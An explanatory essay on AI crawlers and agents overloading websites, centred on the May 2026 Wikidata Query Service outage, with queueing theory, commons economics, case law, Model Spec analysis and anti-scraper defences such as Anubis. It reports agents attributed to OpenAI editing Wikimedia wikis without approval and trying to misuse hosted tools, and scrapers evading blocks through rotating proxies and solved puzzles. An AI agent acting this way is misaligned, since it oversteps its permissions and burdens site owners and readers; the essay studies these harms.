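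A query can take far more work than a page view. To show Wikipedia's article about a painter, a server finds one text and formats it, or often just returns a cached copy. A query of a few lines can request all pairs of painters who were born in the same town and died in the same year. If the database held 100,000 painters and compared each one with every other, it would make about five billion comparisons. Good database software avoids most of them by grouping the painters by town first, but the job is still much bigger than fetching a page.

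Caches, which help Wikipedia handle surges in page views, are also less useful for the query service. A cached result helps only if someone sends exactly the same query before the data change, and the service normally picks up Wikidata edits within minutes. The service stops queries that run too long and returns a timeout error. The processor time spent on them is wasted, and a client that retries the same query wastes more.

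### Thursday to Monday

The outage began at 15:10 UTC on Thursday, May 7, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which summarises Wikimedia's incident report. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out. By 17:00, the query servers in Wikimedia's Virginia data centre (eqiad) had fallen further behind on updates than the foundation's service targets allow, while those at the other main data centre, in Dallas, were keeping up. Engineers recorded both observations in a bug tracker entry, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026).

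The servers fell behind because their database software, Blazegraph, rejected some updates with code 429 ("too many requests") while under load from the scrapers. The updates came from the streaming updater, a program that copies each change in Wikidata to the query service. Blazegraph had a built-in limiter that rejected requests when a client used too much of its capacity, and the limiter treated the updater like any other client.

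The data can go stale quickly when changes arrive faster than the database accepts them. In a hypothetical case where ten changes arrive every second and the database accepts only seven, it has processed 42 minutes' worth of changes after an hour, so its data is 18 minutes old. The gap keeps growing as long as the database accepts fewer than ten a second. In May, six servers ended up answering queries with data more than 20 hours old.

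The stale data then triggered a safeguard in Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata. When the query service falls too far behind, Wikibase slows requests to Wikidata to limit the growing backlog of changes. This makes sense when a burst of edits causes the delay, but in May the cause was a burst of queries from scrapers. Slowing edits did not reduce those queries, and it made people and programs wait to add facts to Wikidata.

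On Friday morning the engineers took the main query servers in Virginia out of service for a little over an hour so updates could catch up without competing with queries. The delay began to grow again after the servers returned. The engineers then limited the most aggressive clients, which reduced the timeouts but did not end the outage. One engineer had written a simple change that would let the updater past the limiter, but did not want to install it just before a weekend without thinking through the side effects. The outage continued through Saturday and Sunday.

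On Monday the engineers read the query service's logs and found a scraper they had missed. Once they blocked requests that matched its pattern, timeouts returned to their usual level. Novaknown gives 13:50 UTC that day as the end of the outage, which had lasted 94 hours and 40 minutes.

The scrapers' traffic explains the timeouts, but the stale data and slowed edits also depended on a fault in Wikimedia's design, which was that the limiter applied to the updater. If the limiter had exempted the updater, people would still have waited for answers, but the data would probably have been much fresher. The engineers planned to test that exemption soon afterwards. In the longer term, they wanted to move the limiter from the database to a gateway in front of it, where it could reject excess queries before they reached Blazegraph.

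### How a sample hid a scraper

Until Monday the engineers had worked from a sample of one in every 128 web requests across all Wikimedia projects. Such a sample takes little storage and works well for finding a crawler that sends millions of requests, but it works much less well for finding a client that sends a few requests that each use a lot of server resources.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a scraper uses ten addresses and sends one query a minute from each. Every query keeps one processor core busy for the whole minute, so the scraper permanently occupies ten cores. In an hour it sends 600 queries, and about five of them appear in the sample. Wikimedia's page views, at roughly 35 million an hour, contribute about 270,000 entries. An engineer who sorted the sample by number of requests would find the scraper near the bottom of the list. Any one of its addresses would probably not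 appear at all, since the chance that the sample misses all 60 of its requests is

*(127 ÷ 128)⁶⁰ ≈ 62%*

The scraper's 600 queries would use ten hours of processor time. Serving 600 ordinary pages would use four minutes, at the 0.4 seconds per page assumed in earlier examples.

A larger sample would only partly solve this problem. Even with every request included, a ranking by number of requests would place this scraper low because it would leave out how long each request took. The query service's logs are more useful because they contain each query and its response, so an engineer can look for queries that time out. Wikimedia's engineers have not said how many queries the missed scraper sent, so it may have escaped the sample for a reason other than low volume. Low volume would fit their follow-up plans, though, which are to add instructions for diagnosing traffic directly from the logs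 and to look for better ways of analysing the service's traffic as it arrives.

The limits that the engineers based on the sample also restricted some legitimate users, and Wikimedia later lifted the limits.

### Trouble before May

The engineers had run into the same difficulty six months earlier. On November 10, 2025, the query service fell behind twice, first for about 20 minutes in Dallas and later for more than two hours in both main data centres. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records that the staff "didn't see any blatantly abusive traffic with our typical tools", so two of them searched the logs by hand. They banned one client that gave a generic name and seemed to send only malformed queries, but the load had already passed, so they couldn't tell whether the ban helped. They closed the task after listing repairs to a monitoring dashboard and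 a plan to ban some abusive queries in advance.

Novaknown reports that scrapers took the service down completely in January 2026. *New Database Back End for WDQS*, which explains Wikimedia's choice of a replacement for Blazegraph, reports smaller failures too, with about one incident a week serious enough to affect the service's targets.

Blazegraph is a large part of the problem. Its developers abandoned it in 2018, and Wikidata has kept growing. In April 2025 a Wikimedia engineer described the database as increasingly unstable and said that repairing an earlier case of corruption had taken about 60 days. Patel-Schneider compared four open-source query engines on Wikidata queries and found Blazegraph significantly slower than some of the others. QLever was the fastest, and Wikimedia chose it as the replacement after six months of its own tests. A Wikidata contributor writing in The Signpost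 (2026) expects the move by summer 2027, but feels that Wikidata's challenge has been relationships between people, not technology.

A faster engine would have let the service handle more queries in May, because a query that takes a tenth of the time leaves the processor free to run nine others. It might not have prevented the outage, but this is hard to judge because nobody has published how far the scrapers' demand exceeded the service's capacity.

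### The agents that Wikimedia attributed to OpenAI

Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the results of a separate investigation on October 5, 2026. The foundation began it after reports that OpenAI's agents were misusing other websites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that most of the crawled pages came from Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library. The foundation said it "believes" OpenAI ran these agents, and that their traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" of the query service in May. According to Novaknown, the foundation relied on its own findings and on research by outside groups,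 including METR, which evaluates AI models.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story, went further than the foundation, stating that the agents' visits and queries seemed to have triggered the disruption. In its incident report, the foundation blames "aggressive web scrapers" and doesn't mention OpenAI. Nobody has publicly identified the agents as the scraper that the engineers found on Monday.

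OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов со сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, says the company's continuing investigation had not yet established that its activity affected Wikimedia in May. This doesn't contradict the foundation, which had said only that OpenAI's activity might have contributed to the outage.

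The published totals can't settle the matter because they don't show when the queries arrived or how much work each one took. Suppose the agents sent 300,000 queries and each used ten seconds of processor time. If they all arrived during the outage, they came at nearly one a second and kept about nine cores busy. Spread over six months, they would arrive about 53 seconds apart and occupy a fifth of one core. That load would hardly matter over six months, but could do real damage to an already struggling service if it all came during the outage.

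OpenAI should be able to work out the timing from its own records, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company was reviewing 50 petabytes of them for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations about such activity, according to Novaknown. Wikimedia says it found the agents through its own investigation, and has not said whether OpenAI ever notified it. An operator of many agents may therefore not know which services its agents have burdened until months later, if at all.

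Nothing in the foundation's findings suggests that the agents were trying to bring down the query service. The service exists to answer questions, so an agent that looks up facts there is using it as intended. If the agents did contribute to the outage, they strained a fragile service as a side effect of their task. But agents also behaved badly in other ways. The foundation found that they had edited its wikis without approval and had tried unsuccessfully to misuse tools it hosts, though it found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data.

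The foundation complained mainly about the work that other people's agents create for it. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Deckelmann on "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". She says the foundation is already paying for the increased traffic. She asks AI companies, at a minimum, to run their systems so that non-profit sites can "easily identify" them and choose how those systems interact with the sites' services.

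Proposals such as Web Bot Auth try to provide reliable identification of bots. If the scrapers had used it in May, the engineers could have limited each operator by name and told it about the problem on the first day. They would still have needed to check how much processor time each operator's queries used, because a few queries that used a lot of it could go unnoticed in the sample even if all were correctly labelled.

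## Harm that no single agent intends

Wikimedia's engineers may never learn how much any one client contributed to the outage in May. Even with full records, they might not be able to tell, because the harm a request does depends on how busy the server already is. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a way to calculate that harm.

### The cost of one more request

Suppose a server can handle *m* = 100 requests a second and receives *L* requests a second on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean response time in seconds, including the wait, is

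*1 ÷ (m − L)*

At 50 requests a second, a page takes 0.02 seconds. At 90 it takes 0.1 seconds. Since *L* requests arrive every second and each takes this long, the clients together spend *L* ÷ (*m* − *L*) seconds waiting for every second that passes. One more request raises that total by

*m ÷ (m − L)² = 1 ÷ (m − L) + L ÷ (m − L)²*

The first term on the right is the time the sender of the new request waits. The second is the delay the request causes everyone else. Dividing the second by the first gives *L* ÷ (*m* − *L*), the number of seconds other people lose for each second the sender waits.

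In the table, human readers send 20 requests a second in total, and every crawler sends one a second.

| Crawlers | Total requests a second | Mean response time | Delay that one more request causes others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 0.03 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 2.3 |
| 70 | 90 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 9 |
| 79 | 99 | 1 second | 99 seconds | 99 |

In the last row, a request needs only a hundredth of a second of processing on average but delays other requests by a total of 99 seconds. On a quiet server, usually no other request is waiting behind it. At 99 requests a second the queue rarely empties, so the same hundredth of a second holds up one request after another. The total is equivalent to a hundredth of a second for each of 9,900 requests. The crawler's operator sees only a page that took a second to load, and if the crawler is collecting training data, nobody is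 waiting for the page.

The model also shows why it is hard to divide the blame. If any one of the 79 crawlers left, the mean response time would fall from one second to half a second, so each operator is, in a sense, responsible for half the delay. But if all 79 left, readers would save only about 0.99 seconds, far less than the sum of the 79 half-second contributions. An 80th crawler would bring arrivals up to the server's capacity, and the queue would then keep growing. With 200 crawlers the site would be down and would stay down if any one of them left, so each operator could truthfully say that its own crawler made no difference.

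These figures assume that requests arrive independently and at random, and that the server processes them one at a time in order of arrival. Processing times are assumed to vary randomly, with the same average for people and crawlers. They also assume that nobody gives up, the average load stays constant, and a second of delay matters equally to everyone. In practice, crawlers often send requests in bursts and ask for pages that take more work, which makes the delays worse, but readers also give up, which shortens the queue. If every page took the same time to process, the wait in the queue would be half as long, but it would still rise steeply near capacity.

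### Pigou's tax, Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The economist Arthur Pigou analysed costs of this kind in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks that burn the woods beside the line. If the railway doesn't have to pay for the trees, it will run more trains than if it did. Pigou proposed a tax equal to the cost that falls on others. In the queueing model, the right charge per request would be the value of 0.08 seconds of other people's time with 50 crawlers, and of 99 seconds with 79. A flat price per page would therefore be too high on a quiet day and far too low on a busy one.

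The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of why individuals don't solve the problem themselves. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds, but all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin had little faith in appeals to conscience, because other herdsmen would take advantage of those who held back. He favoured "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and legal limits. The same thing can happen on a busy server, where a company that slows its crawler makes the site faster for its competitors' crawlers and may be the only one to slow down.

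Unlike Hardin's pasture, a website has an owner who can at least try to turn visitors away. A server also usually recovers soon after the requests stop, whereas an overgrazed field can take years. Lasting damage is more likely to come from how people respond, for example when a volunteer gives up running a site or an owner puts its pages behind a login.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that Hardin's outcome isn't inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases of pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals that their users had managed successfully for generations, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features. It was clear who could use the resource. The users helped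 make the rules, which suited local conditions, and the people who checked for violations were users or answered to them. Penalties started small, disputes were easy to settle, and the government let the users organise themselves. Large systems were built up from smaller groups.

The big AI companies might meet these conditions, since they are few, they know one another, and several already take part in standards bodies such as the IETF. The operators who use residential proxies do not. LWN could not tell how many operators were behind the 1.3 million addresses that swamped it last summer, whereas Törbel's villagers could count the cows in a neighbour's barn in winter.

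### Whether a tiny contribution can be wrong

One might still deny that any single operator does wrong, since its own requests do so little harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and by the end the victim is in agony, although no single turn makes a noticeable difference. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers were still acting wrongly. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

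Parfit reached the same conclusion about harms with more causes than necessary. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can escape blame by pointing out that the man would have died anyway. The 200 crawlers on the crashed server are in a similar position. Parfit held that the group that causes a harm together is the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Removing any 121 of the 200 crawlers would bring the load down to 99 requests a second. There are a vast number of such groups, and nothing in the logs singles one out. The principle therefore supports the complaint that the operators collectively did wrong, but it doesn't determine which of them should have stayed away.

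Some philosophers think no special principle is needed. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that we should judge such acts by their expected effects. This works well when a server is busy but still running, because each extra request adds a definite average delay under the queueing model, but less well when the server is so overloaded that one request more or less changes nothing.

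Parfit also held that people act wrongly in such cases if they know that enough others are doing the same thing to cause harm together. Companies that run large crawlers almost certainly know this by now, but an AI search agent opening one page for one user typically has no information about how many other visitors the site has.

### A court asks what others would do

The United States District Court for the Northern District of California considered this argument in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000). Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let people search auctions from more than a hundred websites in one place. Its crawler collected listings from eBay, making about 100,000 requests a day. The court ordered the company to stop crawling eBay while the case continued.

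The two companies had first disagreed over how Bidder's Edge should search eBay's site. eBay was willing to accept a query each time a Bidder's Edge user searched, which eBay thought would put less load on its servers. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in bulk so that its own searches would be faster. After talks failed, eBay blocked 169 network addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks with rotating proxy servers.

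eBay could not show that the crawler had done much harm. By its own figures, Bidder's Edge sent at most 1.53% of the requests it received. It claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 in damages for ten months, which it worked out by charging Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of running the whole system. The court pointed out that eBay had not shown that the crawler had added anything to those costs or interrupted its service. eBay also compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day. The judge replied that for the comparison to hold, fewer than two in every hundred customers would be robots, and the other customers would neither see them nor be disturbed by them.

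The court ruled for eBay mainly because of what other companies might do. If Bidder's Edge could keep crawling, other auction sites would probably start too, until eBay's system slowed down or failed. About 65 crawlers of the same size would have matched all the traffic eBay then received. Bidder's Edge's own history made the prediction more believable, because it had removed eBay's listings when eBay asked but put them back after learning that other sites were carrying them.

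eBay's legal claim was trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the Supreme Court of California limited such claims, by four votes to three according to Samson, who edits an online library of internet cases. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel argued that any unauthorised use of its computers was a trespass. The majority disagreed. It held that the owner must show that the messages damaged the computers or impaired their working, or threatened to. The judges said that if some of the language in the eBay decision were read on its own, as making mere use of a computer enough, it would misstate the law.

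The majority read the eBay decision as depending on the argument about imitation. It did not reject that argument, but noted that Intel had not shown that others were likely to copy Hamidi. It also described a case that the website Ticketmaster lost because the load was very small and the court saw no prospect of "dozens or more parasites joining the fray". In another case, the internet registrar Register.com could not measure the burden of a competitor's searches, but it won partly because other companies would probably have done the same.

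A site owner in 2026 could easily prove that other crawlers are likely to come, because others already have. For this kind of trespass, the owner also doesn't have to prove that the crawler's operator meant to cause harm, only that the operator meant to use the computer without permission and that harm resulted. But these decisions concern California law, and the order against Bidder's Edge was only preliminary. The decisions also don't help against a scraper whose operator nobody can identify.

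### The agent, the operator or the whole population

An agent that opens 30 hotel websites to find its user the cheapest room may be perfectly aligned, as Hammond and colleagues define alignment. If 100,000 people ask their agents to do this on the first day of the school holidays, the hotels' servers may fail even though every agent did what its user wanted.

Agents could be built to take other people's delays into account, but they would still need to know how busy the server is, and they normally see only their own requests. A slow reply may mean the server is busy, but it could also come from a distant server or a poor connection. The language model also may not control the load, because it chooses which page to open while ordinary software typically decides how many requests to send and whether to retry after an error. If that software is why xAI's fetcher sends six requests per question,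 teaching the model better values would not change that number.

The operator is better placed because it can count all the requests its agents send to a site and cap the total. A large operator also has some selfish reason to hold back. In the example with 70 crawlers and 20 human requests a second, one more request delays others by 0.9 seconds in total. About 0.7 seconds of that delay falls on a company's own requests if it runs all 70 crawlers, but only 0.01 seconds if 70 companies run one each. Dividing the same number of crawlers among more companies therefore makes the problem worse. The incentive to hold back is weak when a company doesn't mind waiting, as with training crawlers, and the other 0.2 seconds fall on human readers in either case.

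No operator sees the other operators' traffic, but their combined traffic determines whether the server fails. The site's owner sees the total but often cannot tell who is sending it. Aligning the whole population of agents would mean finding a rule that keeps their combined demand within the server's capacity, however many operators there are. This task is more like allocating fishing quotas or airport landing slots than training a model.

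### Many copies of one model

Agents from one company are often copies of the same model, so they can make the same choices. If ten websites offer the same file, a thousand people would probably spread themselves among the ten, because they search differently and have different habits. A thousand copies of a model that receive the same question and the same list of sites might all pick the first one. Each choice is reasonable, since any of the sites would do, but together they send all thousand requests to one server. Choosing a site at random would solve this. Copies can also act at the same time, for instance if they all wait exactly ten seconds after an error and then retry together.

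Having the same model everywhere is also an advantage, because its developer can alter the behavior of every copy with one change. The moral question "What if everyone did that?" is usually hypothetical when a person asks it, but for a widely used model the answer is close to a prediction, because copies tend to make the same decision in the same situation. The developer should therefore judge a habit such as opening 30 pages per question by its effect when millions of copies have it.

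OpenAI's published rules for its models, revised on October 29, 2026, mostly address one action at a time. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), reports that a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. A new value, "act with care", extends a model's concern beyond the user to other people its work affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

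Opening one more web page breaks no social norm, so every fetch in an overload could pass this test. OpenAI knows how many agents it runs, so it can foresee the consequences more easily than any one agent can. None of the new principles that 日本時事新聞 describes addresses what many copies of an agent do together.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had a similar gap in its list of risks. It named misaligned goals, mistakes in carrying out a task, and harmful instructions from users or developers, but an overload can happen without any of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new list consists of manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions. This list doesn't cover overloads much better. OpenAI did write in 2025 that changing how models behave could not deal with every risk by itself.

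Mowshowitz also noticed that users can now explicitly override the principle about controlling side effects, which no user could do before. He regretted the change, though according to an AI model he consulted, it had no practical effect. OpenAI also added a stricter rule that models must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. That could matter to small sites, because an agent that mistakes a real server for part of a test may not limit the load it puts on that server.

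A site has little authority under these rules. In the 2025 version, text that a model reads on a web page has no authority as an instruction, and according to Mowshowitz the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged. The rule protects users, since otherwise any malicious page could take control of their agents. It also means that if a site posts a request for AI agents to come back later, the model may consider it as information but need not obey it.

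Anthropic takes a different approach in the "constitution" it released for its model Claude in January 2026. Lawfare describes it as setting out high-level values that inform Claude's responses without dictating exactly what to do in each situation. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. A model with a considerate character might show restraint in cases that no rule anticipated, but it would first have to find out that the server was overloaded.

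### Experiments with shared resources

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models show such restraint when they do have the information. It introduces the GovSim simulations that Hammond and colleagues cite. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can catch ten tons each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 tons each from a full lake, 25 tons remain and grow to 50, and the same catch the next month empties the lake.

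*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, a 2026 paper about unequal power among such agents, attributes most of GovSim's failures to models that could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. One remedy, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), was a prompt that told each agent the sustainable catch and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. Piatti and colleagues had found that this made the resource last considerably longer. Willis and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 when they had agents explicitly consider the future.

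GovSim's five agents are copies of one model, as are the teams in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the same lake scenario. GovSim's failures are evidence that copies won't cooperate simply because they think alike, since they will all take a little more if each reasons that doing so is harmless.

A later experiment, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), let five agents propose and vote on rules that the simulation carried out. The rate at which the whole group survived rose by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five whatever they did. The first result fits Ostrom's findings about villages. The second has a parallel on the web, where good rules can stop crawlers from wasting a server's capacity but can't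 make a small server big enough for everyone who has a reason to use it.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies agents that overuse a shared energy supply, comparing what they take with the best plan for the whole group and with what self-interested users would take. If the best plan would have sustained the supply, the agents failed to coordinate; otherwise, the supply was too small. Few site owners can make this comparison, because they would need to know which requests in their logs were necessary.

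None of these experiments closely resembles web crawling. GovSim's agents know how much of the resource is left, can talk to one another, and will need the resource again next month, which is rarely true of agents that fetch web pages. A model that succeeds in GovSim might therefore still behave badly on the web. GovSim's best result, survival in 54% of runs, also comes from a model far weaker than those in use at the end of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what current models would do.

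### Negligence and disguise

The harm from bulk crawlers is mostly ordinary corporate negligence, like a haulage firm's failure to check what its lorries weigh. An operator that retries against a failing server, or downloads the same file hundreds of times a day, could avoid the harm with little effort, and no theory of many agents is needed to show that it should.

Negligence law is harder to apply when each operator has been careful, as Hammond and colleagues point out. It is harder still to apply to agents that run on people's own computers, because each user may send only a few dozen requests. A court could try to hold the developer responsible, on the grounds that the developer designed the agent and knew how many people used it. That would extend negligence from single acts to the pattern they form. Parfit and the eBay court also looked beyond single acts to the pattern, in different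 ways.

The other objection is that much of the traffic comes from people who know they are unwelcome. Someone who switches to home connections after a site blocks them knows the owner objects and carries on anyway. "Well-intentioned" is the wrong description for sites such as the Linux kernel's, where disguised scrapers appear to make up most of the load. Most of these operators presumably want the data and don't mean to crash the server, but that is a weak defence once they know the effect.

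The economic argument still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on good intentions. Hardin's herdsmen are selfish, and Pigou's railway company cares only about its profits. If several disguised scrapers read the same site, each operator still gains from its own scraper's requests, while others bear most of the delay. These operators also meet Parfit's condition about knowledge more clearly than anyone else. But the objection does affect the choice of remedy. Better values in the model or an agreement among operators could reduce the load from companies that use their own names, but a scraper built to evade blocks will do what its operator wants, and that operator has already refused to cooperate.

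## What blocking achieves and whom it shuts out

When a scraper's operator ignores requests to slow down, the site's owner can only serve the scraper or refuse it. Refusing works if the server can recognise the scraper and if refusing it takes less work than serving the page. Owners generally start with the simplest test, checking the name a program sends, and adopt stricter ones as operators change their scrapers to pass. The stricter tests also block more people and programs that the owner would gladly serve.

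### Names, addresses and countries

A site owner can block a crawler by name by setting the server to refuse any request whose User-Agent contains, for example, "GPTBot". Unlike robots.txt, this works without the crawler's cooperation, but only if the crawler gives its real name. Weinberg writes that blocking by name can be effective against well-behaved bots, but that it gives their operators a reason to hide who they are. It can also remove a site from search results. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of how news sites treat AI crawlers, calls active blocking all-or-nothing because it can also stop the same company's other activities, such as indexing the site for search.

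Some scrapers are poorly disguised as browsers and report extremely old version numbers. Code4Lib's *Blocking Bots*, a page of advice by library programmers, mentions libraries that had some success blocking visitors with such version numbers. A scraper's operator can get around this by changing the number.

Site owners who can't rely on crawlers' names can block network addresses instead. A common tool, fail2ban, reads the server's logs and blocks addresses that show signs of abuse. This works well against a scraper that sends thousands of requests from one address. It fails when every request comes from a new address, because each address is blocked only after it has sent its single request.

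The next step is to treat a whole network as one visitor. *Actually stopping AI scrapers from taking down my server* (2025) describes how the owner of a small code host did this. The scrapers came from two blocks of 65,536 addresses each at Alibaba, so limiting single addresses would have achieved almost nothing. The owner set one limit per block and showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for programs, to anyone who exceeded it. That slowed the requests at first. One of Weinberg's institutions blocked all of Alibaba's cloud servers, since hardly any readers browse from a rented server. Ryabitsev also banned entire networks, which occasionally blocked a harmless link checker.

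Some of Weinberg's respondents went further and blocked everyone in Singapore, Hong Kong and Brazil. After a surge from Dublin, another blocked only the Dublin visitors whose User-Agent was not properly configured. Residential proxies defeat all of these methods. A scraper can use home connections in the site's own country, and an owner who blocks a home internet provider also blocks its customers.

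Some of the institutions complained to the company named in a bot's User-Agent, or to the cloud provider whose machines the bot was using. They had limited success, mostly with cloud providers.

### The arithmetic of Anubis

Iaso's program Anubis tests visitors without identifying them. It sends the browser a short text, and the browser adds a number to the end and computes a hash of the result. The hash is a string of 64 digits, each with 16 possible values (0 to 9 and a to f), that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The browser tries one number after another until it finds a hash that begins with enough zeros. Nobody knows a shortcut, but the server can check the answer by computing a single hash.

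Each digit has a one in 16 chance of being zero. If the site requires *d* zeros, a difficulty of *d*, the average visitor needs

*16 × 16 × … × 16 (d times) = 16ᵈ tries*

so each extra zero multiplies the work by 16. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy measured how quickly a small cloud machine, which Google provides free, could do this work. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, puts it at about 2.1 million hashes a second. The phone times below assume that difficulty 5 takes five seconds, since Ryabitsev says it takes "a few seconds" on a mobile device.

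| Difficulty | Average number of tries | Free cloud machine | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the default) | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |

These are averages, and about one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of tries. At difficulty 5, the phone would take over 15 seconds to let that visitor through.

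The same puzzle is a much greater burden on a phone than in a data centre. The phone computes hashes more slowly, drains its battery and, as Ryabitsev reports, gets uncomfortably warm. Its owner has to wait, but a crawler can fetch other pages in the meantime. A pass also lasts seven days by default, so a crawler that keeps its pass can fetch thousands of pages after solving one puzzle, while a person may have solved it to read a single page. Ormandy calculated that the free machine could earn passes to 11,508 sites in about six minutes. He concluded that the challenge costs AI companies practically nothing and mainly burdens people with slow devices.

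The Linux kernel's code site has been a test of this argument for about a year. At difficulty 4, Anubis was extremely effective for a few months, until the bots came back and solved the puzzles. Ryabitsev's team raised the difficulty to 5, which annoyed users more but worked for another few months, until the bots solved those puzzles too. By August 2026, about a third of the site's 6 million daily requests for commits were getting through.

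A rough calculation shows how little computing the scrapers need. The kernel site's puzzle includes the visitor's network address, so a scraper that keeps changing addresses can't reuse a pass for long. If each of the 2 million requests that pass every day needed its own solution, at half a second each, the scrapers would need a million seconds of computing a day, or about 12 of Ormandy's free machines running day and night. That is slightly less computing than the site uses to produce the pages. If each address made four or five requests with one pass, three machines would be enough.

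Anubis probably worked at first because the scrapers' software couldn't solve the puzzle, or wasn't set up to try, rather than because solving it took too much computation. The talk *Self hosting self defense* describes a small server where the bots never tried the puzzle. The second period of relief at the kernel site is harder to explain this way, since those bots could already solve the puzzles. Some may have given up on any page that took too long. The lull that followed Google's action against the proxy network IPIDEA in January 2026 may also have contributed.

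Raising the difficulty again would do more harm than good. At difficulty 6, the phone would take well over a minute, while a scraper operator would need at most about 200 small machines for the same 2 million requests.

### Commercial filters, logins and lost features

A company that filters traffic for many sites can recognise a scraper that any one owner sees only briefly. Cloudflare offers a free tool called Turnstile, which, according to Code4Lib, usually lets a visitor through immediately and at worst asks them to tick a box. Some of Weinberg's institutions noticed a clear improvement after using Cloudflare more. At one, the surges still appear in Cloudflare's charts but no longer affect the site. Others worried that they would depend on the company forever, or that scrapers' developers would concentrate on beating a filter that so many sites share. One institution noted that it was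 paying Amazon for protection against bots running on Amazon's own cloud.

Cloudflare made blocking much easier in September 2024 by introducing a one-click block on AI crawlers, which more than a million customers had chosen by July 2025 (Khaleej Times, *How AI crawlers scrape the internet at large just changed*). Cloudflare (2025) presented its default block on new sites as a matter of permission and compensation, and its later changes also have little to do with server load. In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that, from September 15, new sites would by default block training crawlers and agents only on pages that show advertisements. Few wikis, code hosts or university repositories carry advertisements, so most of their owners would still have to turn on the block themselves.

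Lee and Becker also planned to treat a crawler that combines search with training as a training crawler, which would have shut Googlebot out of any site that blocked training. In August, Montti's *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (2026) covered an anecdotal claim that this was already happening. On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and controls that let a site stay in search results while disallowing AI training. These controls may satisfy a publisher, but a crawler that still visits for search can put as much load on the server as before.

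A login is a stronger barrier, because most bots are built to read public pages. Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to use one, partly because they doubted it would work for long. They also felt that even a free account went against their purpose of making collections available to everyone, and some had partners whose programs can't log in. They were more willing to consider logins for sensitive material, such as artefacts from Indigenous communities. One respondent also had a new collection of transcribed handwritten documents, which would be especially useful for training handwriting-recognition models.

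Site owners can also remove the pages that take the most work for their servers to generate, as Ryabitsev and the developers of museum-digital have done. No scraper can get around this, but every reader loses those pages too.

### Welcome visitors turned away

University repositories are especially vulnerable to the side effects of blocking because people mostly find their papers through search engines, aggregators (services that gather papers from many repositories) and other indexes, which all send programs to collect the listings. In April 2025 COAR said that some institutions had begun blocking machine access and were inadvertently shutting out aggregators, indexing services and directories. A repository that does this may run smoothly but lose readers because they no longer come across its papers.

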